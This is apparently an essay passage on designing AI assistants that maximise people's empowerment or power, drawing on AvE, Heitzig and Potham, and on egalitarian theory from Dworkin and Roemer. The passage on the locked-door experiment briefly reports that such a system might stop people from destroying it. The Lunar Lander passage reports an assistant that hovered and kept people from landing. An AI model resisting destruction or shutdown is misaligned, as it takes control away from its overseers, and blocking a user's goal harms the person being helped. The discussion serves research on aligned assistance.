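Some researchers want AI systems to aim at people's abilities directly. Their usual starting point is empowerment, which the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

empowerment = maximum of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here A is what the person does, S is the situation that results, and H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S) is how uncertain an onlooker would be about the result, and H(S | A) is how uncertain the onlooker would still be after learning what the person did. The difference is how much the person's actions determine the result. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

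Suppose Cara's reading device has two buttons, one for contracts and one for letters. If both work, her choice determines which kind of document opens, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If each button opens the wrong kind 10% of the time, her empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the device ignores the buttons, it is zero. With eight reliable buttons for eight kinds of document, it would be 3 bits. An assistant can increase her empowerment by repairing the buttons, without knowing which documents she likes.

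*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea in a simple simulation, where a person was trapped in the middle of a grid by blocks that an assistant could move. An assistant that tried to maximise the person's empowerment always freed them to reach their goal, in 4.8 steps on average. One that tried to guess the goal was faster if it had only two candidates and one of them was right. But if it considered every square a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time. Sometimes it put a block on the goal square, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues.

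Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game, with an assistant that could override their controls but couldn't see the landing site. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary assistant and 33% of the time with one whose reward included a rough measure of empowerment. When this measure had too much weight, however, the assistant tended to hover and prevent people from landing, because a lander in the air has more places to go than one on the ground.

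Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measured how much influence people's actual actions have, instead of the most influence they could have. Actual influence is easier to estimate in complicated settings. They tested their method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated player in the human role. In one cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 when the assistant used their method, 69 when it acted at random and 5 when it used the method from *AvE*.

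Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They trained a model to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. Of 18 people who tried it, 78% preferred it to a strong alternative, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The training used existing human-written code and needed no ratings.

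All these systems help one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to a similar grid in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In 27% to 96% of the grids they generated, depending on the conditions, the assistant left the bystander with less control than a baseline assistant did. An office assistant could have the same effect by reserving all the best meeting rooms for one manager.

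### Sharing power among several people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that covers everyone affected. They define a person's power as

power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + …)

Each p is the probability that the person would reach a certain goal if they had that goal. Squaring the probabilities makes the measure favour reliable options. Someone who can be sure of reaching either of two goals has 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance of reaching each has zero bits, because 4 × 0.25 is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

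The sum inside the brackets is roughly the number of goals a person can reach. Heitzig and Potham in effect divide 1 by this number for each person, add up the results, and try to keep the total low. This protects people from losing their last real choice. If Ann drops from two options to one, her part of the total rises from 1/2 to 1. Giving Ben a million options instead of two can't make up for this, because it lowers his part by less than 1/2.

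They tested the objective with a robot and a person whose goal was behind a locked door. The robot didn't know the goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. Their mathematical analysis suggests that such a system would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. It would usually let people pause it, but might stop them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help.

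### What Ben can still fake

Under this objective, Ben gains nothing by claiming that short answers make him miserable, because the formula doesn't include reported satisfaction. The assistant also gains nothing by lowering his standards, because learning to want less wouldn't make him able to do more.

But Ben can hide what he is able to do. Suppose he and Ann can each reach one goal per unit of computing time, and he convinces the system that he needs three units per goal. Heitzig and Potham's way of combining people then gives him 63 of the 100 units. That is less than the 75 he got by claiming c = 3 under equal welfare, but more than the 50 he would get by being honest.

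An employer could prevent this by adding up everyone's bits of power instead. Tripling the units Ben needs per goal lowers his power by the same number of bits however the employer divides the time, so they would get 50 each. This is the product rule in another form, and it has the same drawback, because Cara would get nothing extra for a real obstacle.

As in the fruit-picking example, this lie has almost no downside for Ben if the system relies on what he tells it, but if the system watches him work, he has to fumble with tools he knows how to use. He might also not bother to learn a skill as long as the assistant makes up for the lack of it. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to teach people useful skills, which would work against this.

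Their model doesn't settle how serious the problem is. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), they derive a similar objective from axioms and state that people in the model respond only to what the system has done so far, rather than choosing their best response to its overall policy. The model therefore leaves out people playing helpless to get more help later.

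### How much help people would have insured

An employer who decides to help Cara still needs to know how much to give her. Dworkin's answer is a hypothetical insurance market in which people have equal wealth and know how common blindness is, but not whether they themselves are blind. According to the Pomona College course notes, the government takes the average policy these people would buy, collects the premium from everyone through taxes and pays the benefit to those who have the condition.

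Suppose 100 employees have 50 units each and two of them are blind. If the average person would have paid a premium of 1 unit, the employer collects 100 units and gives 50 to each blind employee. Cara, who is blind, ends up with 99 units whatever her mood, and her sighted colleagues end up with 49.

The scheme also limits what others have to pay. Some disabilities are so expensive to compensate that people wouldn't buy full cover against them. Michael Otsuka objects that people with partial cover would still prefer the abilities of those who escaped the misfortune, so the division fails the envy test. According to *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Dworkin replies that people should face equal risks, not end up equally well off. Otsuka says that eliminating all such envy would require "mutually shared misery", because no amount of money can fully compensate some people. Dworkin's standard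 doesn't require this, but it may leave some people with benefits that don't meet their basic needs.

To apply the scheme, an AI would have to estimate how common each disability is and what difference extra computing time makes to people who have it, which are questions of fact. It would also have to estimate how cautious people are and what they would have bought without knowing their own condition, so the scheme still depends partly on preferences. But it averages these over everybody, so if Ben claims that he would have paid nothing instead of 1 unit, the average premium falls by only a hundredth of a unit.

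A larger difficulty is that real people already know whether they can see, so the 98 sighted employees all have a small interest in understating the cover they would have bought. They greatly outnumber the two who would gain by overstating it. The AI could study the insurance people actually buy, but their purchases partly reflect how much money they have, and somebody would still have to check who is blind.

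### Options that nobody wants

More options are not always better for a person. Myers and colleagues mention a couple who want a child, although having one will leave them fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might discourage them from having the child. Ann gains little if the assistant gives her four tools she will never use and takes away the one she relies on, even though a simple count of her tools rises by three.

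One reply is that people's goals change and are hard to predict, so options they don't want now are still worth keeping open. Heitzig and Potham's measure also allows for people who make mistakes when they face too many choices. In one of their examples, the best menu for a moderately reliable person has about six options. But neither reply helps the couple, who know what they want and are willing to give up other options to get it.

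Myers and colleagues prove that increasing a person's influence raises a guaranteed minimum for how well they do on average. The proof assumes that their possible goals are spread evenly over every situation that could arise, that they can eventually reach any of these situations, and that the system looks far enough ahead. Real goals aren't spread evenly, because most people care a great deal about a few things and not at all about most others.

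Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest that a system could give more weight to goals a person is likely to have, as a compromise between empowering people and serving their preferences. But if the system learned the weights from Ben's behaviour, he could again benefit from inflating his preferences, for example by acting as if he cared only about projects that need a lot of computing time.

Even without such weights, somebody has to decide what counts as a separate goal. If Ben can produce two kinds of report in ten fonts each, he has 20 options, or 4.3 bits of power, while Ann, who can produce eight kinds of report in one font, has only 3 bits. Almost everyone would say that Ann can do more, but that assumes reports matter more than fonts. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list of goals from what language models have learned about people in general, without data on any particular individual.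 Ben would then have little influence over the list, but it might leave out unusual goals.

Giving people power can also harm others. *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a user may want help planning an attack. An employer who refuses to count such abilities is again using a standard of what people ought to be able to do.

### Roemer's argument that resources lead back to welfare

Cohen's man with painful arms is a problem for any measure of ability, unless we say that he lacks the ability to move them *without pain*. Cohen doesn't deny that the man lacks this ability, but thinks that anyone who has to describe the lack this way is really counting welfare. If freedom from pain is an inner resource, it is also unclear why a cheerful temperament or a capacity to enjoy cheap wine would not be one.

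In 1986 the economist John Roemer developed a worry of this kind into a proof. He argued that equality of resources implies equality of welfare once it includes inner resources.

The argument begins by redescribing differences in taste as differences in resources. Suppose again that Ben needs three times as much computing time as Ann for the same welfare. We could say that everyone's welfare is x × e, where x is computing time and e is an inner resource, perhaps some chemical in the brain. Ann has an e of 1 and Ben has an e of 1/3. On this description, they have the same tastes but unequal resources, so someone who believes in equal resources seems to owe Ben something.

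Roemer uses several axioms to determine how much. The rule has to work for a very wide range of cases, and its divisions must be efficient, so that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. It must also satisfy three further conditions:

- Symmetry: people who are alike in every relevant way get equal treatment.
- Monotonicity: if society has more of some resource, nobody ends up worse off.
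- Consistency: the division of ordinary goods stays the same whether we list an inner resource separately or treat it as part of how a person gets welfare from those goods.

If Ann and Ben both had an e of 1, symmetry would give them 50 units each. If Ben's e then fell to 1/3, Ann couldn't gain, because restoring his e would make her worse off, which monotonicity forbids. So Ben must get at least 50 units. This excludes the rule that maximises total welfare, which would give him less. It still allows equal shares, but consistency rules them out. Any difference in how much people get out of goods could come from a hidden inner resource, so the rule can't treat a taste differently from a handicap with the same effect. Roemer proves that only equal welfare satisfies all the axioms together, which means Ben gets 75 units.

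Critics reject the consistency axiom because it requires an employer to treat Ben's impatience like Cara's blindness whenever the two have the same effect on welfare, whereas Dworkin's theory depends on telling them apart. This objection seems right to me, but it means a resource egalitarian needs an independent way to decide which inner traits are resources. Dworkin's test of whether people endorse their tastes is one attempt to provide one.

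A defender of Dworkin could reject monotonicity too. In the earlier computing market, Ann's welfare was 120 when Ben was indifferent between daytime and overnight units. If Ben learned to get three times as much out of each daytime unit, he would bid up the daytime price and Ann's welfare would fall to 90. Society would have more of an inner resource and Ann would be worse off, but Dworkin thinks nobody is entitled to the old price.

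An AI designer faces a similar question when listing the goals that count towards a person's power. If "being content with the assistant" is on the list, Ben's dissatisfaction matters again. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, contentment would be only one goal among many, so Ben would gain little by exaggerating his dissatisfaction. He would gain much more if the designer gave contentment a large weight.

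*Dworkin's Paradox* presents its argument as complementary to the one from equal resources to equal welfare. It starts from Dworkin's bigot, who is unhappy in an egalitarian society. Its model divides a fixed total of welfare among people who each have an opinion about how to divide it. Each person's share depends on how closely the actual division matches their opinion. If one person wants equal shares and the other wants 99% for themselves, the first gets 72% of the welfare and the second gets 28%, because the greedy person is so disappointed.

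People could lie about how they think welfare should be divided in order to get more. But if two people keep adjusting their claims in response to each other, both end up asking for half. In a larger group, if everyone else wants equality, a person does best to want it too. These results assume that welfare consists only of agreeing with how welfare is divided, so they don't cover expensive tastes like Louis's. He could hold moderate opinions about the division and still need plovers' eggs.
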